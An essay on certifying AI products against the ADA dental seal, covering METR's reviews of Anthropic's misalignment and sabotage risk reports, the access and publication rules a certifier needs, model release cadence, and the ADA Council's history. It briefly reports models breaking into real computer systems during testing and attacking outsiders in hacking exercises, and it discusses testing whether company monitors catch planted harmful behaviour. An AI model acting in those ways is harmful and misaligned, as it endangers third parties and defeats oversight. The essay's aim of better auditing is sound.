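A certifier could not have granted a seal for the broad claim based on this review, even though the reviewers agreed with the claim. The Council asks whether the evidence shows that a product works, and Jurkovic and colleagues found Anthropic's evidence insufficient. If a manufacturer measured fluoride with a test that gave the same reading whether or not chalk had bound it, the Council would have to refuse the claim as unproven, even if other knowledge suggested that the toothpaste worked.

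The provisional grade that Crest received in 1960 would not fit either, because Crest needed only more studies to earn the higher grade. In Anthropic's case, the reviewers doubted the measurement method itself, and more results from the same method would not remove that doubt.

Their reason for agreeing, that the model's capabilities are limited, also holds only until the next model, and outsiders are struggling to measure how capable models are. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Those tests concerned research ability more than the ability to cause harm covertly, so they bear on the misalignment case only indirectly. But a certifier that relied on limited capabilities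 would need tests hard enough for the model to fail.

The review was still useful. Someone who read only the public report would have overrated Anthropic's monitoring, and METR corrected that without publishing the withheld examples. A seal could not have done this, because it would have shown the agreement without the reservations.

### More access and fewer published details

METR's access has not grown steadily over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reviewers saw both the redacted and unredacted versions, an internal review by Anthropic, and written answers to questions, and they interviewed staff. In its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and had more than two dozen questions answered. Both reviews had more to go on than the one in October 2026,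 which used a single document. The three latest pieces of work differ widely:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days' access to the model with its reasoning visible | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
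| Assessment of AI's effect on the pace of research, November | A private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |

The September assessment also appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR (2026) wrote the first draft and approved the final text, but a reader cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

By November METR had its new access, which it used to examine how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. That speedup matters for safety because models could improve faster than anyone can test them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, the sort of finding that deeper access is meant to produce.

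According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said this was to protect confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might have interpreted this evidence differently, so they would have benefited most from seeing it.

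Cotra warned against this in September. She argued that outsiders may have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one. She also thinks developers' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify, and that outside investigators should focus for now on producing evidence.

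Her argument is strong, but it does not settle what to do when the evidence is dangerous to share. For example, publishing a developer's best methods for speeding up research could help its competitors speed up too. A certifier could instead have a second reviewer examine the evidence separately, then publish whether the two reviews agree. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes also giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

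An evaluator can sometimes have deep access and still publish its evidence. METR spent a month in early 2026 assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. In a later progress report, METR (2026) wrote that the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

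### Employees who talk to reviewers

Documents show only what somebody wrote down, so a reviewer who wants to know whether a company ignored a warning sign usually has to ask the people who saw it, and those people have to feel free to answer.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily this can go wrong. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company announced on October 9, 2026, that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

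The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public does not know what information the researchers shared or what the rules allowed, so it cannot tell which account is right. The accounts are also partly compatible, because someone whose job is to inform an outside evaluator can break a rule on sensitive information if the rule does not say what the evaluator may be told.

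A certifier can learn from the dispute without settling it. Before a review starts, the certifier and the developer should agree in writing on who may talk to reviewers, about what, and through which channel. The certifier should be able to interview staff without a manager present. The developer should promise not to punish employees for honest answers given under those rules, and should tell the certifier if it dismisses anyone who took part. The Council can test a toothpaste regardless of what the manufacturer's staff say, but a reviewer of the broad claim may have no way to learn what an employee knows except by asking.

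### The least access a certifier should accept

Even an honest developer may not know everything in its own records, and preparing for an outside review can help it find what it missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

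In the wider search of 481 million transcripts that followed, a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic used Claude to review them. A person reading one a minute would have needed more than 75 working years. A certifier would also have to use AI for a job this size, but it should use a different developer's model for at least part of the work, in case Claude overlooks faults it shares with the model being examined.

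For the narrow claim, a certifier should have at least:

- ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot identify as the certifier's, to check that the product on sale behaves like the one submitted
- a test version with simulated money, in which the certifier can run thousands of errands and read the model's reasoning
- the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, its permissions, and the safeguards that are on
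- the code of any program that controls payments, and permission to attack it
- every test of the claim that the developer has run, including failed and abandoned ones
- a sample of real payments and complaints, chosen by the certifier, with customers' names removed

None of this requires the developer to reveal how it trained the model, so a company that refuses probably has a reason other than protecting trade secrets.

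For the broad claim, the certifier needs the same openness about the models that the company uses internally, released or not. It also needs:

- the full safety case without redactions, and answers to follow-up questions
- versions of the models with safeguards off, and access to their internal signals
- records of how the company trained the models, including changes it made after seeing bad behaviour
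- transcripts of internal use that the certifier selects, not the developer
- a chance to plant examples of harmful behaviour and count how many the company's monitors catch
- records of incidents and near misses
- private interviews under the protections described above

With all of this evidence, a certifier could describe how well the monitors work and whether the company follows its own rules. That would justify a dated report on the broad claim, but still not a certification mark.

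### What to publish in place of the data

An AI certifier should publish more than the ADA does, since outsiders have fewer ways to check its work. METR already does some of this. When it updated its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) published both versions, with an appendix on the differences between them. A certifier's public report should contain:

- the exact claim, the version of the model, and the dates of the review
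- the assurance level, and what the certifier asked for but did not get
- the number of trials and failures, with ordinary use and deliberate attacks listed separately
- the methods, in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat them with its own questions
- a list of the important evidence that the certifier saw but cannot publish, with the reason for withholding each item
- whether the conclusion would change without the withheld evidence
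- the developer's rights over the text, and any change of substance that it requested
- any disagreement among the reviewers

The developer should be able to correct factual errors and ask for real secrets to be removed, but not to veto the report or edit its conclusions.

For the narrow claim, the certifier can require the decisive evidence to be public, because a count of errands and unapproved payments reveals no secrets. A notice might read: "In 3,000 simulated errands, the assistant made no payment without approval. We also read the payment program's code, which the developer does not publish, but our conclusion does not depend on it." If a developer will not allow such a notice, the certifier should refuse the mark.

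## Keeping the mark valid when models change

The Seal can last five years because a toothpaste can stay the same that long. A customer who buys a tube in the fourth year gets the paste the Council judged, unless the manufacturer has told the ADA about a change. AI developers replace their models every few weeks and alter them in between, so a mark on a model can soon apply only to a version nobody uses.

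### How often developers release models

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives an earliest retirement date for each current model. These dates seem to fall exactly a year after launch, so they also show when each model came out. The website endoflife.date, which tracks software lifespans, lists OpenAI's releases, and Google publishes a dated log of its releases.

| Line of models | Releases in 2026 | Days between releases |
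|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6 (February 5), 4.7 (April 16), 4.8 (May 28), 5 (July 24), 5.5 (September 22) | 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Claude Mythos | 5 (June 9), 5.1 (September 1), 5.2 (November 9) | 84, 69 |
| OpenAI's leading model | GPT-5.4 (March 5), GPT-5.5 (April 23), GPT-5.6 Sol (July 9), GPT-6 Astra (September 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (November 17) | 49, 77, 56, 75 |
| Gemini 4 in Google's app | Argon (October 13), Neon (November 18) | 36 |

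Anthropic released a new Opus every 57 days on average. At that pace, about 30 successors to Opus 4.6 would be released before a five-year mark on it expired. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app about five weeks after Argon's general release.

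Older models remain available for a while. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release, and OpenAI generally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a widely available one. A business that builds a shopping assistant on a fixed version can therefore keep using it long after the public has switched to a newer one.

A developer can still retire a model quickly. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice and gave exactly that for Opus 4.5, announcing on November 23, 2026 that it would retire the model on January 22, 2027. A business with a mark for an assistant built on Opus 4.5 would have those 60 days to switch models, adapt its software and earn the mark again.

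### Changes without a new name

A fixed version number gives some protection, but many customers use a name that the developer can reassign to a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one such name, "chat-latest", which refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it on May 5, 2026 and assigned it to a new version on May 28, June 24 and August 6. Google went further in October, when it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An assistant built on the older model would have switched to the newer one with no change to its code.

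Even a preview model can improve while keeping the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. This alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the new version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

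The model is also only one part of an assistant. The company that sells the assistant writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before every conversation. If someone deletes the line "Always confirm before paying", the model stays the same but the narrow claim may become false. Tools matter as much, since an assistant that can only search shops cannot spend money until someone connects it to a payment service. Releasebot's *Google Release Notes* records that on December 3, 2026 Google began a public preview that lets developers change the instructions and the tools mid-conversation. An assistant's instructions and tools may therefore change between the time it greets a customer and the time it pays.

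Many developers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. A shop that trains an assistant to close sales quickly could make it less likely to ask before buying. A payment program outside the model would still block an unapproved purchase, which is another reason to prefer that safeguard.

A certifier can compute a digital fingerprint of a downloadable model's weights file, and any copy with the same fingerprint is exactly the model the certifier tested. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has been downloadable since August 2025, so a mark on the original file could have stayed accurate for more than a year. But anyone can retrain the model or run it without safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A mark on downloadable weights should therefore specify the fingerprint and exclude every altered version.

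### How much of a model's life a mark can cover

Suppose a review takes *R* months from the day of release, and the model is in main use for *L* months before a successor takes over. If people use it equally throughout, the mark covers at most

(*L* − *R*) / *L*

of that use, or none if *R* is longer than *L*. The true share is lower if the review starts late or the developer changes the model after the test.

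The ADA does not publish how long a Seal review takes, but it expects most reviews for its new mark on professional products to take six to ten weeks. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's newest Astra for about 2.5 months. If a six-week (1.4-month) review had started at release, 44% of that time would have remained when it ended, or (2.5 − 1.4) / 2.5. The table applies the same calculation to other products and includes a three-month review for comparison.

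| Product and period of main use | Length of that period | Covered after a six-week review | Covered after a three-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toothpaste with an unchanged formula | 5 years | 98% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, launch to retirement | 427 days | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra, until GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 days | 44% | None (15 days late) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, until Opus 5 | 57 days | 26% | None (33 days late) |
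| Gemini 4 Argon, until Neon | 36 days | None (6 days late) | None (54 days late) |
| GPT-6 Sol, until GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 days | None (35 days late) | None (83 days late) |

The second row is for a business that keeps one version until the developer withdraws it, and its coverage is close to that of toothpaste. The rows below it are for people who always use the newest model. A mark is therefore much more practical for an assistant built on a fixed version than for "ChatGPT" or "Gemini".

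By the same formula, a review can take at most one-fifth of a product's life if the mark is to cover four-fifths of it. That allows a year for the toothpaste but only 11 days for a typical Claude Opus model.

Late results are already common. UK AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability on December 1, 2026, 89 days after the model's release and two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded it. UK AISI may have had the results earlier, and it was not issuing a mark. METR's October review of the broad claim covered Anthropic's models as of July, but Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by October.

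### Testing before release

The calculation starts the clock on release day. A developer that cooperates can give the certifier the model earlier, and then much of the delay disappears. If the certifier gets the model *A* months before release, the covered share rises to

(*L* − *R* + *A*) / *L*

up to a maximum of 100%. With two weeks of early access, a six-week review would cover 51% of Opus 4.8's main use instead of 26%, and 22% of Argon's instead of none. With six weeks, it would cover all of both.

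Evaluators rarely publish how long they had to test a model, but the known periods are short. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 for the assessment in the model's system card. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for longer. In early August, it announced that its preliminary tests could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of two danger levels in its safety framework, and it released the model about four weeks later. OpenAI had started testing before that announcement, and the four weeks were part of its own schedule, not an outside reviewer's.

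Ten working days is plenty for the basic test of the narrow claim. Artificial Analysis found that Neon took about 21 minutes and cost about $6.44 per task on its general set of difficult tasks. At those rates, 3,000 errands run 100 at a time would take about 10.5 hours and cost roughly $19,000, close to the $20,000 on the ADA's old application form. Most shopping errands should be quicker and cheaper. People trying to trick the assistant into paying would need more time, but they could reuse attacks that worked on earlier models.

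Reviewing the broad claim takes much more than ten days, because reviewers have to examine a safety case and records of training and internal use. Some of that work can begin before the model is finished, and evaluators already inside the company have a head start. The company can still change the model after giving early access, so the certifier has to check that the model on sale is the one it received.

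Developers may resist early testing if it delays a release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted a delay for Astra, but it did so because of its own tests. If a certifier wanted six weeks for testing before every release, Google would have to delay Argon for longer than it kept Argon as the main model in the Gemini app.

### What a previous model's result is worth

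A comparison of OpenAI's models shows that a certifier could go badly wrong by carrying over an earlier result and skipping most of the review because a new model closely resembles the last one.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the institute's hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 56 days later, took it over in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. Eleven successes in 11 runs put the true success rate at 76% or higher with 95% confidence, so luck is a very poor explanation for the difference.

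A certifier that accepted the claim "This model cannot break into a well-defended company network unaided" for GPT-5.6 Sol in July would have had good evidence, but by September the claim would have been false for its successor. According to UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), specialists had reviewed the test network's security design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Capability is the right measure for a claim that relies on a model's limits.

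A quick check might have missed the change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares the same two models on short tasks that each test a single skill. The average success rate rose only from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, and from 51% to 52% on avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol was already so good at many of these tasks that there was little room for improvement. The difference was larger when a model had to combine the skills in one long attack.

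A successor can also be safer. In the invented hacking exercises, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in most runs and Mythos 5.1 almost never did. A model can also improve on one claim while getting worse on another. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was much harder to trick into ignoring its safety training than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra attacked outsiders more often in those exercises. The certifier can therefore reuse its test, but needs to run it again on the new model.

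### Deciding which changes matter

Repeating the full review after every change would be wasteful, since many changes don't affect the claim. Under the ADA's rules for product families, a company can add a new flavour of a toothpaste without a separate review. An AI certifier could likewise certify a family of closely related model versions and require a new review only for a material change, meaning one that could make the certified claim false.

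*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and how customers access the model, and define what counts as a material change. It acknowledges that experts have not agreed on a threshold, such as how much a model's abilities must change before it needs a new certificate. Accountants, by contrast, have working rules for how large an error must be before it matters to investors.

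For the narrow claim, a certifier can at least judge kinds of change in advance. Here are some real ones from 2026:

| Change | Material to the claim about unconfirmed spending? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights | Probably not |
| OpenAI fixed a small fault in how GPT-5.4 handled images | Yes, if the assistant reads prices or buttons from screenshots |
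| Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes, because a different model answers |
| Google let developers add tools during a conversation | Yes, if a new tool can spend money |

General scores are a poor trigger for retesting. Neon scored only one point more than Carbon, another Gemini 4 model, on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but five points more on a visual reasoning test when both ran at the "high" effort setting. Neon's score on that test fell by five points at a still higher setting, so the certificate has to name the effort setting as well as the model.

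Names are also a poor guide to which models belong in the same family. OpenAI offers approved security professionals GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it trained specifically for work such as testing whether an attack succeeds. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a "cyber permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon for approved customers. These versions exist because they respond differently to dangerous requests than the ordinary versions do, so they should never share a mark with the ordinary versions if it covers such requests.

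Family certification saves the most work, but the certifier has to trust the developer to report changes and classify them honestly. A developer facing a launch date will tend to classify its changes as minor. The certifier should define a material change before it sees the new model, and treat any change of weights as material until a test shows otherwise.

### Lapsing, retesting and monitoring

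A stricter certifier could cancel the mark automatically whenever the product changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a version of this "live certification", in which a material change flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed it. In aviation, an organisation must similarly seek an amendment to its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. Automatic cancellation suits software well because a mark on a website can disappear within minutes, whereas a Seal printed on a carton stays there until the shop sells the tube.

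The mark would seldom be valid on a frequently updated product if every change cancelled it. If a certifier took six weeks to review each version of "chat-latest", the mark would have been valid for one day between May 5 and August 6. Automatic cancellation also gives the developer a reason to postpone repairs. If a fault lets fraudulent shops trigger payments, the developer should fix it the same day, and should not lose its mark for doing so. The certifier could let the old mark stand for a week after an urgent fix while it retests.

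Retesting can be largely automatic. The certifier keeps a set of errands, runs it on every new version, and renews the mark if the failure rate stays under the limit. Developers already do something similar. OpenAI, for example, reran tricks found in earlier testing periods to make sure they did not work on GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's results on GPT-6.2 Astra came out only two weeks after the model did, which suggests how much time a prepared test can save.

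An automatic test finds only the failures that its designers thought of. If the certifier reuses the same errands, the developer may learn to pass them without improving the assistant elsewhere, so the certifier has to keep writing new ones. Tests can also become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview first completed UK AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and UK AISI has since built a series of harder ones. For the narrow claim, a harder test would include a fraudulent shop that uses a trick nobody had invented when the certifier wrote the earlier test.

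Continuous monitoring can catch some of what the tests miss. Suppose an assistant handles a million errands a day and normally makes one unapproved payment per 5,000 errands, until an update raises the rate to one per 500. The assistant handles about 10,000 errands every 15 minutes, so the expected number of unapproved payments in that time rises from 2 to 20. A program that compares payments with approvals would detect the increase almost at once.

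By then about 20 customers would have lost money. A refund repairs most of the harm when an assistant spends small sums, but monitoring cannot protect a mark for the broad claim if the first clear signal is a catastrophe. Monitoring also requires access to live records, which raises privacy problems, and is impossible for a model that people download and run on their own computers.

For the narrow claim, these methods work best together. The mark would name a fixed configuration and link to a page showing whether the mark is still valid. A new model, tool or system prompt would trigger the automatic test, and people would attack the assistant again after any major change and at regular intervals. If the monitored failure rate rose above the limit, the developer would lose the mark until it fixed the fault. This would take more work than a Seal that lasts five years, but computers would do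 most of it.

### Certifying procedures instead of the model

A company's procedures usually change more slowly than its models. A certifier could therefore check whether the developer tests each model properly, and leave the verdict on each model to the developer.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard of this type. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to identify and handle the risks of its AI. ANAB, an American body that approves certifiers, granted its first accreditation for the standard in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an auditing firm. Certificates for ISO management systems normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

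Getting certified takes a mid-sized company four to nine months, according to an estimate on stateofai.pages.dev, a website about the AI industry. A model review that took this long would finish after the main life of every frontier model in the first table had ended. The delay matters less here because the certificate covers the organisation, but for the same reason it doesn't show how a particular model behaves. A company could assess a risk, document it, assign someone to manage it and still release a model that spends money without asking.

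AIUC-1 is closer to a product seal. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* describes it as a certification standard for a specific AI system or product. Ada, a company that sells AI customer service agents, is unrelated to the dental association. Another holder, UiPath, makes office automation software and was certified in March 2026.

The standard has 51 requirements on matters such as privacy, security and reliability. Auditors review the company's operational controls once a year and test the product at the start and then at least quarterly, according to AWS's *axigetik*, a listing for a consulting service. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the tests check for false statements, unsafe use of tools and weaknesses attackers can exploit, and the company fixes any problems found before it gets the certificate. The company also receives a full report and a badge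 for its website.

Quarterly tests are frequent by dental standards but can still miss an entire model. If a company always used OpenAI's newest Astra and was tested on September 1 and December 1, it would adopt GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and replace it with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, before the next test. The auditor would have to retest whenever the company changed models. The certificate applies to one product, not the underlying model, so buyers should also check which version and tools the report covers. Another company cannot claim the result for a product built on the same model.

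Neither standard specifically covers whether a frontier developer keeps its own promises about severe risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that outsiders check this. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

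The reviewer first turns a general promise into specific duties. If a company promises that its safety case will remain accurate after release, for example, the reviewer might check whether it has:

- named two people to watch over the safety case
- a procedure for passing serious incidents to the engineer on call
- a system for sorting users' reports
- a review of possible threats every quarter
- a meeting about the safety case after each release

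The reviewer then checks a random sample of these duties against records and interviews. This works even if the company has replaced every model since the last review, because each release leaves a record of whether staff did what they promised.

Homewood and colleagues compare three ways of timing the reviews. A company that commissions one whenever it likes may choose a moment when it looks good. Yearly reviews give outsiders more assurance, though staff may behave better around the expected date and problems can go unnoticed in between. Reviews triggered by a release or serious incident come when the danger is greatest, so any extra care staff take because of the review is useful. But these reviews may delay a release, which companies are likely to resist. For companies that want more than a minimal review, Homewood and colleagues suggest one every 12 months.

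That was reasonable in May 2025, but Anthropic has since released five versions of Opus in under eight months. A yearly reviewer could still examine how the company handled several of those releases, chosen without advance notice. But the reviewer would discover a serious failure months late, possibly after the model had gone out of use. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes matching the timing to the subject, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, a separate review for each major release, and automatic monitoring of the model's behaviour.

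A compliance review also takes the framework as given. Homewood and colleagues distinguish it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep risks acceptably low if the company followed it. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass a compliance review easily while one with a demanding framework fails. A mark for compliance should be worded something like "Followed its published safety framework in 2026", because "Certified safe" would suggest that the reviewer had found the models themselves to be safe.

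## Choosing who certifies and who pays

A dentist who recommends a toothpaste with the Seal has seldom seen the manufacturer's data. The patient trusts the dentist, the dentist trusts the ADA, and the ADA relies on the Council. AI has no such chain of trust, and anyone building one must decide whose judgement it should depend on and who should pay for it.

### What a professional body brings

The ADA's most obvious asset is expertise, since its members treat the disease that the toothpaste is supposed to prevent. It also has a reputation to protect, because giving the Seal to a useless toothpaste would embarrass every dentist who had recommended it, and dentists' dues help fund the association.

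A rarer advantage of the ADA is that its members meet the customers. A dentist sees the same patients for years and can mention the Seal when one of them asks what to buy. An independent laboratory may test toothpaste just as well, but it has nobody to tell customers the result in person.

The ADA can also afford to refuse an applicant. At the 2014 rates, 400 products would have brought in about $2.6 million a year even if each had paid separately, while the association's total revenue is well over $100 million.

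But a professional body has interests besides fees. It sells advertising in its journals, protects its members' incomes and competes with neighbouring professions. In the 1940s these interests seem to have affected what the Council published.

### Cod liver oil and vitamin D

In August 1930 the Council accepted cod liver oil, a rich source of vitamin D, as an aid in preventing tooth decay. The expert report it published two years later cited two comparative trials, with 32 and 78 participants. Hujoel, a dental researcher at the University of Washington, could not tell whether the Council also knew of a third trial from early 1930. Britain's Medical Research Council thought the early results promising but not yet trustworthy. By 1945 the ADA's journal had printed more than 170 advertisements for vitamin D products, about a third of them with the Seal.

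On February 1, 1945, the journal announced that claims for vitamin D against tooth decay were "not acceptable". The five-sentence announcement cited no research. The Council's rules required very strong evidence for a claim that contradicted accepted data, and gave particular weight to evidence from the previous three years. Hujoel found two trials from that period, and both favoured vitamin D. The smaller, with about 200 children, reported up to 75% less decay. The larger, with about 250, reported 63% fewer new decayed surfaces per child.

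*Private Interests and the Start of Fluoride-Supplemented High-Carbohydrate Nutritional Guidelines* (Hujoel, 2022) uses the ADA's internal records to trace the announcement to a dispute over advertising. The American Medical Association (AMA) let toothbrush manufacturers claim in its journal that brushing prevented decay, whereas the ADA's journal advertised the same brush without health claims. In 1943 the maker of the best-selling toothbrush placed 17 advertisements in the AMA's journal and two in the ADA's.

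The next year, an ADA trustee obtained the power to act on the Council's behalf in advertising matters. ADA officials asked the AMA to change its policy and eventually suggested that the ADA should control dental claims in the AMA's journals. The AMA refused. The officials then objected to an advertisement for vitamin D milk in the AMA's journal, and one of them, probably the Council's secretary, wrote the announcement for the Council to approve. By then, an AMA council had decided to accept the vitamin D claim, but the secretary seems to have kept this from the ADA Council's members until they had all voted.

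Hujoel suggests that professional rivalry influenced the Council's decision more than the ADA's income did. Diagnosing a vitamin deficiency was a physician's job, and some of the dentists on the Council misdescribed the vitamin D research when they defended the decision. The members were probably not trying to protect the ADA's income. Their chairman had told the trustee in 1943 that the Council had never been "an advertising agent for the ADA", and its rulings had often cost the association money.

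At the time, about half the Council's members were scientists or physicians. The Council then declined to accept claims that toothbrushes prevent decay, and soon learned that the ADA planned to shrink it and admit only dentists. By 1950 it had six members, all dentists.

ADA officers also decided to back dentist-applied fluoride before the Council did. In 1946 the ADA's central office asked the Council to consider these products, and the Council declined because nobody knew how much harm they might do. In 1947 the editor of the ADA's journal decided "on his own responsibility" to publish an editorial recommending the treatment. The Council heard about his decision at its annual meeting and changed its position. One member called this way of deciding "bad policy", and said holding out would have created "an embarrassing conflict". The members heard new trial evidence that the treatment worked,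 but apparently none about its safety.

Hujoel states several limits to this history and warns that none of these sequences of events proves causation. He worked from the ADA's side of the quarrel. The AMA also cited no evidence when it began to accept vitamin D. Four expert panels contradicted the Council between 1944 and 1952, but one prominent paediatrician may have influenced two or three of them. Hujoel has little doubt that the Council would have accepted dentist-applied fluoride anyway, and he calls the Council "remarkably accurate" on toothpastes, toothbrushes, rinses and other matters within dentistry. He also has a position in the debate, as he argues that a low-carbohydrate diet would make most fluoride unnecessary.

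### Whether vitamin D prevents decay

If vitamin D prevents tooth decay, the Council's reversal deprived children of a useful treatment. The main evidence is Hujoel's own 2013 review, which pooled 24 trials with 2,827 participants and found 47% less decay among those who received vitamin D. Hujoel concluded that the certainty was low, and the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York agreed. In 19 of the trials, the examiners were not blinded to the treatment. The median dropout rate was 47% among the trials that reported it, and there were signs that unfavourable trials had gone unpublished.

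Later studies are less favourable. In *Examining the causal association between 25-hydroxyvitamin D and caries*, Dodhia, West and colleagues (2021) studied gene variants that raise vitamin D levels. These variants are largely unrelated to income, diet or smoking, so a difference in decay between carriers and non-carriers would suggest that vitamin D caused it. For children's permanent teeth the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.23. A 47% reduction therefore looks unlikely, but a modest benefit is still possible. The method also provides little evidence about children with a severe deficiency, which was common in the 1930s.

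*Associations of Prenatal Vitamin D status with Oral Health in Offspring* reports on a randomized trial that gave pregnant women either a high or a standard dose of vitamin D and examined 496 of their children at age six. Decay affected 22% of the children in the high-dose group and 21% in the standard-dose group. The high dose did reduce enamel defects in permanent teeth, from 27.5% of children to 15.1%. In their review *Vitamin D*, Grundmann, Hertel and colleagues (2025) regard the vitamin as unjustly forgotten, but even they call for new studies of its effect on permanent teeth.

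The Council may therefore have been right to stop accepting the claim, but it had no good reason to do so in 1945, when the newest trials were the most favourable yet. Its decision to accept the claim in 1930 was also premature. A certifier can reach a defensible verdict for bad reasons, so anyone judging its independence should look at how it made its decisions as well as whether they turned out to be correct.

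### Claims about the sugar industry

Neurath (2025) makes a more serious accusation in *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*. He argues that sugar companies helped steer the ADA toward fluoride so that dentists would put less emphasis on cutting sugar intake.

His documents do show contact between the sugar industry and the ADA. The Sugar Research Foundation, which the industry set up in 1943, employed a public relations adviser who had worked for the ADA. In October 1944 he and the foundation's scientific director met ADA officials, who agreed to "cooperate". The foundation paid for a symposium on fluoride that month and for mailing over 100,000 copies of the proceedings, which did not mention the funding. The incoming editor of the ADA's journal, who later published the fluoride editorial, offered to tell the foundation unofficially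 how the profession regarded particular people.

Neurath works for the American Environmental Health Studies Project, a nonprofit that advocates removing fluoride from public drinking water, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Big Sugar Pushed Fluoride*. The Fluoride Action Network, which campaigns for the same thing, has called him its research director. These affiliations are a reason to check what he infers from the documents, though they don't make the documents false.

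Some of Neurath's inferences go beyond his sources. He credits Hujoel with finding that the foundation's staff influenced the ADA to replace its emphasis on sugar and vitamin D with fluoride. But Hujoel writes that the foundation did not influence the vitamin D decision, and that its contacts with the ADA's office may have had nothing to do with the change on fluoride. The Council also continued to reject fluoride toothpaste until 1960, which is hard to explain if the sugar industry controlled it. An industry can also have selfish reasons for promoting a treatment that works.

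### When the applicant pays

In the 1940s the pressure on the Council came mainly from the ADA's own officers. A commercial certifier is more likely to face pressure from applicants. If developers can choose among several certifiers, a strict one will lose business to a lenient one, even if nobody offers a bribe or asks for a favour.

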